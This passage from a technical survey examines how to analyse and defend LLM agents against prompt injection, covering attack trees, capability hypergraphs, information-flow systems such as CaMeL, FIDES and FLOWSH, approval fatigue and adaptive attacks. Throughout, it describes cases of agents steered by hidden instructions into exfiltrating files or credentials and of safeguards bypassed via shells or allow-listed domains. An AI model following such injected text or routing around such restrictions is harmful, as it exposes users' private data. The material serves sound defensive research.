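Every attack on the email application also starts with the orchestrator, which is vulnerable because it takes the user's request without a filter. But the hostile text arrives in an email, so filtering only the user's requests would remove the attack from the graph without stopping it in practice. The filter would also have to cover the mail that the agents fetch.

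ATAG takes facts about each agent's tools as input, but none of the nine rules in the paper uses them. If a developer removed the drafting agent's ability to search the mailbox, the graph would stay the same as long as the agent could still contact the mail server.

A separate problem is that ATAG's risk scores can count the same step more than once. ATAG scores a result by multiplying the scores of everything it depends on, including earlier results. This causes double counting in the email graph, where the same early steps support several later ones. Suppose each of the six steps works 80% of the time and ATAG gives the rules themselves no extra weight.

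| Assumption | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Six independent steps, each counted once | 0.8⁶ = 26% |
| ATAG's formula, which counts the orchestrator's step four times and the fetching step twice | 0.8¹⁰ = 11% |
| One injected instruction that either controls every step or fails completely | 80% |

This is the problem of shared leaves again, and here it makes the attack look less likely than it is. Gandhi and colleagues describe ATAG as semi-automated and leave larger applications to future work. Based on these two cases, ATAG works well for documenting known attacks but poorly for discovering unknown ones.

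### Capability hypergraphs

In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) considers only capabilities, not models or filters. Each rule has the form "these capabilities together give that one". The rules form a capability hypergraph, a network diagram in which an arrow can start from several points at once.

To find out what an agent can reach, a program starts with the agent's capabilities, applies every rule whose conditions they satisfy, adds the resulting capabilities, and repeats until there are no new ones to add. The final set is called the closure. The analyst chooses a forbidden set of capabilities that no agent should reach, and an agent is safe if its closure contains none of them.

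Spera's smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. For instance, u₁ could be reading customer records, u₂ sending email to strangers, and f sending customer records to strangers.

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | u₁ | Yes |
| u₂ | u₂ | Yes |
| u₁ and u₂ | u₁, u₂ and f | No |

Two safe agents, one with u₁ and the other with u₂, are therefore unsafe together. The minimal unsafe capability sets are {u₁, u₂} and {f}. The set {f} is trivial because an agent with f already has a forbidden capability.

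Spera calls this "non-compositional" safety. The proof uses only an AND gate, and the two server flaws in the MulVAL example work the same way. Joining safe agents can produce an unsafe group whenever some minimal unsafe set has at least two members, since each agent can hold part of the set. If every minimal unsafe set had only one member, any group of safe agents would be safe.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists non-compositional safety first. One of its cases is the hacking group GTG-1002, which used Anthropic's Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. A capability analysis might not have caught this, because the group hid the purpose of the work and each agent could have had the same tools as the others.

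### Checking a group of agents

Spera checks a group of agents by pooling their capabilities. The group is unsafe exactly when the pool contains a minimal unsafe set. This test is correct but requires a complete list of minimal unsafe sets. A program can get the same answer without the list by computing the closure of the pool, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rules. The list is still useful for planning repairs.

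Pooling assumes the agents can use each other's capabilities freely. If they have no way to communicate, the check may raise a false alarm.

Spera's more realistic example is a telecoms company with 12 capabilities, c1 to c12. The forbidden one, c12, would violate a security standard for payment cards. The paper gives these rules:

- c1 gives c3 and c7.
- c2 gives c4, c5 and c8.
- c3 and c5 together give c6.
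- c7 and c8 together give c9.
- c3 and c10 together give c12.

A billing agent has capabilities c1 to c5, and a payment agent has c1, c2 and c10. According to Spera, each is safe alone, but they are unsafe together because they combine the billing agent's c3 with the payment agent's c10.

But the payment agent isn't safe alone. It has c1, which gives it c3, and it already has c10, so it can reach c12 without the billing agent. Keeping the two agents apart would not prevent the violation. Spera names {c3, c10} as the minimal unsafe set and doesn't mention that {c1, c10} is unsafe too. This mistake is easy to make when reading the starting capabilities by eye, and computing the closure would have caught it.

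### The equivalence with Datalog

Spera's main theoretical point is that capability rules can be translated into propositional Datalog, a simple form of Datalog with no variables, and back.

| Capability hypergraph | Propositional Datalog |
|---|---|
| A capability the agent starts with | A starting fact, such as "the agent has c1" |
| "c3 and c10 together give c12" | A rule with two conditions and one result |
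| The closure | Everything the program derives |
| Reaching a forbidden capability | Deriving the statement "forbidden" |
| A minimal unsafe set | A smallest set of starting facts that is enough to derive "forbidden" |

The equivalence is correct, and Spera acknowledges that the basic link between such rules and logic is old. The equivalence lets agent researchers use existing database methods, including ways to record which starting facts led to each conclusion.

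A program can replace the variables in MulVAL's rules with every machine, program and user on a particular network, which produces a longer list of rules of the same kind as Spera's. MulVAL, ATAG and capability hypergraphs therefore use the same sort of reasoning, but their rules describe different things.

The equivalence also shows what the framework can't express. In Datalog of this kind, an extra starting fact never removes a conclusion, so a tool that asks the owner's permission still has to count as a control, not a capability. Spera lists other cases that would need further work, including revocable capabilities, steps that work only some of the time and capabilities whose effect depends on context. Prompt injection only sometimes works, so an analyst using these rules has to assume that it always succeeds or that it never does.

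### Which mathematical claims hold?

Spera correctly claims that adding a capability never makes an unsafe set safe. The use of minimal sets depends on this property. Two of Spera's other claims fail on small examples.

There is a fast method for deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set. This conflicts with one claim that the problem is coNP-complete, because nobody knows a fast method for any coNP-complete problem.

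1. Compute the closure of the whole set to confirm that it is unsafe.
2. Remove one capability, compute the closure of the rest and confirm that it is safe.
3. Put the capability back and repeat step 2 for each of the others.

A set of 20 capabilities needs 21 closures. We don't need to remove two capabilities at once, because any part of a safe set is also safe. If the problem were coNP-complete, this method would prove that P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), which Spera does not claim.

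The argument for coNP-completeness relies on it being hard to decide whether a given blocking set is minimal. But that is also easy, since a program can check whether the set still blocks every attack without each member in turn.

The main difficulty is the number of minimal unsafe sets. The corridor of ten locked doors needs only 21 rules, two for each door and one for reaching the end, and a program can decide with a single closure whether a particular burglar gets through. But the full list of minimal unsafe sets has 1,024 entries, and it doubles in length with each added door.

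When first presenting the framework, Spera also claimed that new capabilities bring diminishing returns. The number of capabilities that an addition brings within reach would be submodular, meaning it would never be larger for an agent that already had other capabilities than for one without them. A program could then choose additions greedily, always taking the one with the largest immediate gain, and be sure of getting at least 63% of the best possible total.

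The three-capability example disproves this claim. An agent that starts with nothing gains one capability from u₁ alone, one from u₂ alone and three from both, because together they also give f. Adding u₂ therefore gives one capability to an agent with nothing and two to an agent that has u₁. The 63% guarantee depends on the claim, so it fails too. A greedy search could skip both capabilities in a dangerous pair because each adds little by itself, and finding such pairs is the reason for using the framework.

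The Datalog paper adds a theorem about updates. When a developer adds a tool, a program can recalculate only the affected results instead of starting again, and Spera claims that the advantage can grow without limit. Updating only what changed is a standard database technique and often saves time. However, the example meant to prove the claim counts work that the slower method wouldn't do, which is calculating the gains from many capabilities that the agent can already reach. By the paper's definition, the program calculates gains only for capabilities outside the closure, and the example has no such capabilities. Update speed is unlikely to matter much for an agent with a few dozen tools anyway, given how quickly MulVAL analysed 2,000 machines.

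### How common are joint dependencies?

Spera also examined 900 records of agents using tools and found that 42.6% contained a joint dependency, a step that needed at least two earlier results at once. The share was 47.4% in the ToolBench collection and 36.5% in the TaskBench collection.

These figures describe the ordinary structure of tasks, not how often a combination of tools is unsafe. For example, an agent needs both a date and a passenger's name to book a flight, which isn't dangerous. The finding does suggest that a diagram with only one-to-one arrows would misrepresent many tasks.

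The Datalog paper attributes the 42.6% to sessions in the telecoms company's deployment, although the original account names two public collections of tasks. It also changes the meaning of a second figure, 38.2%. In the original account, this seems to be how often a simple planning program started a step before all its requirements were ready. The Datalog paper presents it as the share of sessions in which two safe sets of capabilities combined to reach something forbidden, but the original account says explicitly that the results don't show any safety incident.

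An automatic rule identified the joint dependencies in ToolBench, and people checked a sample. Spera planned to repeat the study on two more collections, but the results were still pending. Independent replication would be especially valuable because Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and has written about applying the framework to customer service AI.

### When an attacker can add rules

A closure's accuracy depends on its list of rules, and an attacker may be able to add to that list. For example, an attacker might persuade a user to connect a malicious tool that lets an agent send out any file it can access. New rules can also appear by accident, as when the PocketOS agent found an access token in an unrelated file.

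Spera asks how many rules an attacker would have to add to make a safe deployment unsafe. The answer depends on which rules the attacker can add. If any rule is allowed, a single rule that leads from something the agent already has to something forbidden is enough.

If the attacker has to choose added rules from a fixed list, a program can test every choice. This is practical for two added rules, because a list of 1,000 possible rules contains 499,500 pairs and each pair requires one closure. The work becomes unmanageable only when the number of added rules can grow too. Spera therefore overstates the difficulty in saying that the problem is fast to solve for one added rule but NP-hard, and so impractical in general, for two or more.

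MulVAL could already run a test of this kind in 2005. Ou and colleagues added hypothetical flaws to the network model and used MulVAL to check whether the network would still satisfy its security policy. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, the test took 12 seconds with one hypothetical flaw and 273 seconds to cover all possible pairs. A network that passes the second test can withstand any two new flaws of the kinds MulVAL considers. Knowing this is more useful than knowing that no attack works today, because administrators can't predict which program will have a flaw.

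The same kind of test would suit agents, whose filters sometimes fail, but it can only cover failures whose consequences the rules already describe. MulVAL can derive what an attacker gains from a flaw in a web server because someone wrote a rule for it. Nobody at PocketOS had written a rule connecting an unrelated file to the deletion of the database.

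## Is holding the capabilities enough, or must data flow between them?

A closure lists what an agent could reach from the capabilities it starts with. It doesn't show whether a stranger's text will influence an outgoing message, or whether that message will contain anything private. Two assistants can have identical tools and differ on both points, so judging by capabilities alone will sometimes classify a safe deployment as dangerous.

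The analysis can also label a dangerous combination as safe. A command line can read files, contact servers and install programs, so an analyst who enters it as one capability among four omits most of what it can do. Both errors depend on what each leaf of the attack tree represents.

### Four ways to describe one theft

Here is the Email-Bot theft with four kinds of leaf.

| Leaves | Minimal set | How a defender breaks it |
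|---|---|---|
| Attacker's steps | Get the hidden instruction read, have the inbox gathered, have it sent | Make one step fail |
| Capabilities | Untrusted input, data access, outbound action | Remove one |
| Tools | Mail reader, mail sender | Disconnect one |
| Data flows | A stranger's text influences the decision to send, and private mail goes into the message | Cut one flow |

The mail reader supplies both untrusted input and data access, so the cut set for the same theft has three members when it lists capabilities and two when it lists tools. A developer can check a list of tools directly against an agent's settings. Capabilities are easier to compare across products, but someone has to judge which ones each tool supplies, and the dispute over the insurer's payment tool showed how much depends on that judgement. Data flows are the most precise, but an analyst can rule out a flow only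 if something other than the model prevents it.

### What a command line brings with it

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find research related to a confidential project. One of the papers it finds contains hidden instructions to install a comparison program. The agent downloads the papers, installs the program and runs it on the confidential design document, all through the command line. The program overwrites protected files and sends the document to the attacker.

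The command line brought in the untrusted text, read the private file and sent it out. An unrestricted command line on a machine with private files can therefore be a minimal unsafe set by itself. Capability rules can express this with an arrow from code execution to each of the other three capabilities. An analyst who omits these arrows will wrongly conclude that code execution alone is safe.

A command line can also restore a capability that the developer has blocked elsewhere. In November 2025, Willison described an attack that PromptArmor had demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The project's settings prevented Antigravity's file tools from opening a file of access keys. The model, following injected instructions, read the file through the command line instead.

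Permission settings can hide the same problem. A Python program can do nearly anything the command line can, so a rule that lets an agent run Python without asking is much broader than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such a rule as essentially equivalent to one that allows every command. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any command outright and another 43% had a rule for a whole language such as Python. Auto mode ignores both kinds of rule.

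### The same tools, safe and unsafe

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the three latest emails and send them to a colleague. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. In an ordinary agent, the emails enter the model's context, where a hidden instruction in one of them could change the recipient. In the other approach, software stores the emails under a name and shows the model only that name. The model then calls the messaging tool with the name, and the emails are sent without the model having read them.

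A list of capabilities can't distinguish the two agents, because both have untrusted input, data access and outbound action. But a stranger can redirect only the ordinary agent's message.

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, tries to find dangerous flows with a method called toxic flow analysis. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* describes a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out. In one case Invariant Labs found, an attacker posted a malicious issue on GitHub, and an agent that read it leaked sensitive data from a repository. This can happen even when every tool is fully trusted and works as designed.

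In July 2025, Invariant Labs released a preview of a program that graphs the possible sequences of tool calls. It marks how trustworthy and how sensitive each tool's data is, and whether the tool could send data out. It then scores the sequences that could cause a violation. The announcement includes no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

The method may add less to a capability list than it seems to. Invariant Labs argues that an agent can use any combination of its tools, so an analyst has to consider them all. If the agent can also call them in any order, the graph connects every source of untrusted text to every private file, and every private file to every outbound tool. It then contains a toxic flow whenever the tools together supply the three capabilities, which a capability list already shows. The method can also use records of what agents do in practice, and these may show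 that a flow is rare. But an attacker can try to produce a rare flow, so a defender needs software that prevents it.

### Labels and policies

Information-flow control is a much older idea from computer security that several groups have applied to agents since 2025. Software attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before the agent acts. The label has two parts:

- Integrity records whether the data is trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted.
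- Confidentiality records who may read the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that use these labels. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision was trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

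A designer can require a message to satisfy both policies or just one. If one is enough, the software blocks a message only when untrusted text has influenced the decision to send it and a recipient isn't allowed to read it. This applies the lethal trifecta to each message instead of to the whole agent, so an agent with all three capabilities can still send messages that don't combine them.

Allowing an action that satisfies either policy lets some mistakes through. If an agent has read only trusted data and then emails the wrong Mike, the message passes the integrity policy. Requiring both policies would block the message, unless the wrong Mike is a permitted reader.

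Labels create a problem when an ordinary agent reads even one email from a stranger. Its context is untrusted from then on, so the integrity policy blocks every consequential action for the rest of the session. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the work.

### CaMeL and FIDES

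Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in March 2025, building on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it works like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies which tools to use and how data should pass between them.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values that the program needs.
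3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value. Before every tool call, it checks the tags against the security policies.

A malicious email can make the quarantined model return a false value, but it can't add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. The paper also shows how an attack can cross from one agent to another. An attacker plants text in a database, and the planning model of a separate email agent reads it as an instruction and sends out private information. Keeping untrusted data away from one planner is therefore not enough if another agent passes that data on as a request.

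FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step as it goes and hides only data that would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential. Suppose the user wants the agent to check their email for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. FIDES stores the emails outside the planner's context, and a quarantined model checks them and returns only yes or no to the planner. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details in a fixed format, and FIDES passes them directly to the calendar tool.

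An attacker can still influence a yes-or-no answer, which matters little for a calendar entry but would matter a great deal if the question were whether to pay an invoice. Costa and colleagues did not test these restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them.

They ran the AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now old. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack and the number of successful injections in a separate test.

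| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both agents, and without them FIDES let 21 through. Hiding the data recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points that the ordinary agent lost because of the checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points. According to the paper's introduction, hiding data reduces performance by only 6.3% when the checks are off, but the gap in its GPT-4o results is 23.7 points.

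The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the test couldn't measure what happens when someone mislabels a dangerous field as trusted. They also excluded a few attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, including some that changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions. Such an attack could put a false account number in a summary.

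FIDES also doesn't track what an attacker can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent contacts a particular service only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone watching that service learns something about the file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this omission as a deliberate relaxation. Costa and colleagues argue that a stricter guarantee would block nearly every public action once the agent had read anything private.

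A further assumption is that the user's own messages are trustworthy. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The integrity policy would have allowed this because the instruction came from the user. Either the confidentiality policy or a sandbox that kept Claude from reading the credentials could have stopped it.

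### Following data through a command line

CaMeL and FIDES check a tool call before it happens. That works for a tool that sends email, but nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do. Kim and colleagues therefore built FLOWSH, a command line that monitors each command while it runs. It records every file the command opens and every server it contacts, and combines their labels:

L(command) = L(context and arguments) ⊔ L(files opened) ⊔ L(servers contacted)

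The symbol ⊔ means that the resulting label has all the restrictions of the labels it joins. FLOWSH checks this label before it lets a network request out, because a sent request can't be undone. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them or asks the user.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on 17 office tasks of their own, running each three times, and on 19 attacks. They assumed that once malicious text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it produced. Some runs had an approver who allowed every harmless request and refused every harmful one. Others had no approver, so FLOWSH blocked anything it couldn't show to be safe.

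| Defence | Tasks completed, perfect approver | Requests per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With no approver, FLOWSH completed more of the office tasks than the strict sandbox and was just as secure. On Terminal-Bench, a set of harder command-line tasks, it cut approval requests from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed task, though the completion rate fell from 77.5% to 67.8%. Successful runs also took 17–34% longer.

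FLOWSH completed all 24 runs that involved only trusted data or only public data, with or without an approver. In the 27 runs that combined untrusted input with private data, it completed 21 with a perfect approver and 6 without one. Information-flow control removed the false alarms for tasks that never combined untrusted input with private data, but most tasks that combined them still needed a person's approval.

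FLOWSH's labels can be too strict or too permissive. The tool labels each command as a whole, so opening a private file restricts everything the command writes, even if the file had no influence on it. The tests treated package repositories as trusted, so under the researchers' policy a compromised package could apparently send private data out if the agent had read nothing labeled untrusted. Neelou and colleagues found that compromised packages are among the main sources of confirmed incidents.

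### AGATE: where the data came from, and who allowed the action

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also checks who authorized an action, which data labels don't show. For example, a document's claim that the user has approved all refunds doesn't count, because AGATE accepts authority only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the harness itself recorded. By default, an approval covers one exact request, lasts 30 minutes and permits three uses.

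AGATE also checks where data came from. It keeps fingerprints of text the agent has read and looks for the same text in outgoing requests, instead of passing labels along with the data. This is easier to add to an existing agent than a system like CaMeL, but it can miss data that the agent has reworded, which a label would still cover. In one test, AGATE blocked a request to delete mail, but the agent changed the wording and the next request went through.

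Harmless tasks also copy text. In six of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios, AGATE denied at least one request. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight denials to legitimate copying, two to a confusion of file names and one to a rule that worked as intended. They didn't measure how many of the tasks failed as a result.

They also assembled 153 records of attack chains:

- 76 came from reported incidents and earlier studies.
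- 49 tested different ways of presenting an attack to an agent.
- 28 filled gaps in the kinds of harm covered.

The corpus includes single-step attacks, and a record may show that the agent refused. The corpus also doesn't represent attacks in general, because in the later batches Zhang and colleagues kept only the 14 of 20 candidates that had worked on at least one of two platforms.

Agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the text revealed its purpose and in 23 of 52 when the instructions looked routine, which suggests why judging each step separately is unreliable. The scenarios also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The study can't show how many attacks AGATE prevents, because AGATE enforced its decisions on one platform and only recorded them on the other.

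In a separate deployment, Zhang and colleagues restricted code execution and found that the number of attack chains that used reading tools rose from three to eight. They don't know whether the same attacks moved from code execution to reading tools, but the increase is still a reason to continue the analysis after restricting the command line.

### When does a capability count as removed?

An allow-list limits an agent to approved addresses, but the agent may be able to do more at those addresses than the developer intended. Anthropic's Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now describes an allow-list entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function available at the address, and it blocks requests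 made with any account key other than the user's.

Entries can also become dangerous over time. Willison reports that Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered it and received leaked sales contacts.

A sandbox restricts only what it encloses, and the container in the OpenClaw study left three of the four ways out open. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can let a command run outside it. Timing also matters. Until Anthropic fixed the problem, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a hostile project could run code before any boundary existed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its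 own configuration.

A fresh session removes untrusted input only if the files, memories and saved instructions it loads contain none. FLOWSH partly addresses this by storing labels with the files, so a later session inherits the restrictions. AGATE keeps changes to protected memory files as drafts until an operator approves them, but a shell command that makes the same change may bypass this control.

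Meta's one-way switch, which ends an agent's ability to communicate before it gains access to private data, has a similar gap. The agent could write what it finds to a file, and a later session that can communicate could send the file out. The switch is therefore reliable only if it also covers files and anything else the agent leaves behind.

### How reliable is human approval?

Approval is the weakest of these controls, at least as people use it now. In the controlled study, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic adds that they refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a person who has to approve every outbound action may catch far fewer dangerous ones as the session goes on. Anthropic has also reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure it put at 97% in August 2026, but this is weaker evidence of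 carelessness because most commands are harmless.

Automatic checks stay more reliable over a long session, but they also miss things. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode initially missed 12% of attacks written to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

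Anthropic introduced Plan Mode in Claude Code partly because users tune out repeated approval prompts. People pay more attention to a whole plan, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see. But a user who approves a plan before the agent reads a hostile web page can't know what the page will make the agent do. The approval is much more valuable if software then holds the agent to the plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

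Asking users for approval less often should also help. In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model in FLOWSH's tests with an approver, the first approval request was for the attack itself. The perfect approver refused every one. If real users refused only 17%, as the testers did early in their sessions, most of those attacks would succeed. FLOWSH shows users more information than an ordinary prompt, including which protected files would change and where private data would go, but Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people make better decisions with it.

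## What happens to the analysis when the attacker adapts?

The AgentDojo attacks used to test CaMeL and FIDES were fixed texts that stayed the same whatever the defence did. A real attacker can watch what happens and adjust. An attacker who fails against Email-Bot could respond in several ways:

- Switch routes. If Email-Bot can't write to strangers, the attacker tries to get the data out through a web address instead.
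- Rewrite the attack. If a filter catches the hidden instruction, the attacker rewords it until a version gets through.
- Find a step that isn't in the tree. Perhaps Email-Bot also reads calendar invitations, and the analyst forgot them.

A complete list of minimal attack sets stays correct if the attacker switches routes or rewrites an attack, but rewriting invalidates most of the probabilities that analysts assign to the leaves. If the tree is missing an attack step, the list itself is wrong.

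### Switching routes

When an improvised attack succeeds, the steps the attacker has completed are enough to achieve the goal, so they contain a minimal attack set. If the tree is coherent, a blocking set therefore stops an attacker who improvises just as reliably as one who follows a plan.

Adapting does change how much the attacker can expect to gain. A group of Estonian researchers has studied this since the 2000s, assuming a "rational attacker" who attacks only when the expected profit is positive. In their models, each leaf has a probability of success and a cost, which includes expected penalties, and the attacker earns a prize for reaching the root. In the early versions, the attacker launches every chosen step at once. *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations* (Jürgenson and Willemson, 2010) lets the attacker take the steps one at a time, in an order fixed beforehand. The attacker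 skips any step that can no longer affect the result and stops once success or failure is certain.

Their example is a thief who wants a company's secrets. The thief needs an encrypted file and a password. Bribing an administrator or stealing a backup can provide the file, but getting the password requires both breaking into the system and installing a keylogger (a program that records typing). Suppose each of these four steps costs €10,000 and works half the time, and the secrets are worth €200,000. These invented figures show how much the analysis depends on what the attacker may do.

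| What the thief may do | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Launch all four steps at once | −€2,500 |
| Bribe, break in, steal the backup, install the keylogger, skipping useless steps | €11,250 |
| Break in, install the keylogger, bribe, steal the backup, skipping useless steps | €18,750 |
| Retry any failed step without limit | €140,000 |

In the first three rows, the thief succeeds about 19% of the time. Taking the steps in order doesn't change that rate, but it saves money because a thief who fails to break in doesn't pay for a bribe. That saving makes a company that looked safe worth attacking. Jürgenson and Willemson proved that taking steps in order never lowers the attacker's expected profit, and always raises it if there are at least two steps and every step costs something.

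For one fixed order of steps, their algorithm takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of leaves, if no leaf is shared and the steps succeed independently. But finding the best attack means trying every order of every useful set of steps, and just ten steps can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

### Choosing each step after seeing the last result

A fixed order is still a restriction. Lenin (2015), in *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*, a doctoral thesis, explains the fully adaptive model that Buldas and Stepanenko published in 2012 to remove it. At every point, the attacker can choose any untried step or give up. A step succeeds with probability p, fails with probability q, and otherwise gets the attacker caught, which brings a penalty and ends the attack. If C is the step's cost and F the penalty, the value of the attacker's position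 is

U = the larger of 0 and the best available value of −C − (1 − p − q)·F + p·U(after success) + q·U(after failure)

The value equals the prize once the attacker reaches the root, and zero once the root is out of reach. When all the steps under an AND gate are necessary, the attacker does best to start with the step that has the lowest C/(1 − p), where C is the step's cost and p is its probability of success. This rule favours low-cost steps that are likely to fail, because an early failure spares the attacker the cost of the remaining steps.

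Calculating U exactly is impractical for a large tree. Each step may be untried, successful or failed, so 20 steps allow up to 3²⁰ positions, or about 3.5 billion. Buldas and Stepanenko instead calculated an upper limit on the profit. An attack on an AND gate can't earn more than an attack on its least profitable branch, and an attack on an OR gate can't earn more than the sum of its branches' profits, if the branches share no leaves. If the limit at the root is zero, no order of steps is profitable. Lenin compares this to civil engineering, where knowing a load that a structure will certainly bear is more useful than knowing the exact load at which it breaks.

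In the example, this method gives a ceiling of €90,000. The thief's best result without retries is €18,750, so the ceiling is correct but very loose. A thief who can retry can get €140,000, far more than the ceiling, which holds only for attackers bound by the restrictions it assumes. Lenin criticises the 2012 model for these restrictions, because real attackers do try again and don't always stop when someone detects them.

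### Retrying without limit

Buldas and Stepanenko also considered an attacker who could retry, but who still had to stop when caught. In 2013, Buldas and Lenin dropped that condition too. If a step costs E per attempt and works with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the step costs

E / p

in the long run and always succeeds eventually. The thief pays €20,000 on average for each step instead of €10,000. The cheapest way in takes three steps and costs €60,000, which leaves a profit of €140,000.

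This extra freedom makes the analysis simpler. After a failed attempt, the attacker is in the same position as before, so the step that was best is still best. Buldas and Lenin used this to prove that some optimal strategy never changes course, in which the attacker picks a minimal attack set and repeats each step until it works. The attacker's best profit is the prize minus the cost of the cheapest minimal attack set, or zero if that is negative. So the calculation for the most flexible attacker is the same one Schneier did for the safe, with E/p as the cost of each leaf.

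Shared leaves are still a problem. Buldas and Lenin proved that deciding whether a profitable attack exists is NP-complete, and their exact method takes time exponential in the number of steps. They also give a quick estimate that divides a shared leaf's cost by the number of places where it appears, then works up the tree. In the earlier example, where the goal required a or b, and also b or c, b costs 2 and appears twice, so it counts as 1 in each place, and the total is 2, the correct minimum. In other trees the estimate can be too low, but underestimating an attack's cost is safer than overestimating it.

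Lenin accepts that this attacker, with an infinite budget and unlimited time, is unrealistic. A company that prepares for such an attacker will overspend on security. Lenin considers modest overspending acceptable because assuming this attacker allows the calculation to finish.

The model is hard to apply to agents for two reasons. First, some attackers don't seem to want money, such as the one who compromised Cline's release, who had no obvious financial motive. Second, and more seriously, the proof holds only if the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt, but attackers can often learn from a failed prompt injection what to rewrite.

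### Rewriting the attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations measured how much attackers gain by rewriting their attacks. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

- Three add reminders or warnings to the prompt: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO.
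- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four are separate filters that look for malicious text: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know: Data Sentinel and MELON.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. The others deal with prompt injection.

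The researchers attacked each defence with at least one automated method. A program generated an attack, tested it on the defended system and used the result to generate a better one. For the agent defences, they ran up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios and compared the results with those of a standard attack from the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded and the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

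| Defence | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
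| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack failed every time, even with no defence. Anyone who tested a new filter against that attack on that model would have reported a perfect score, even if the filter did nothing.

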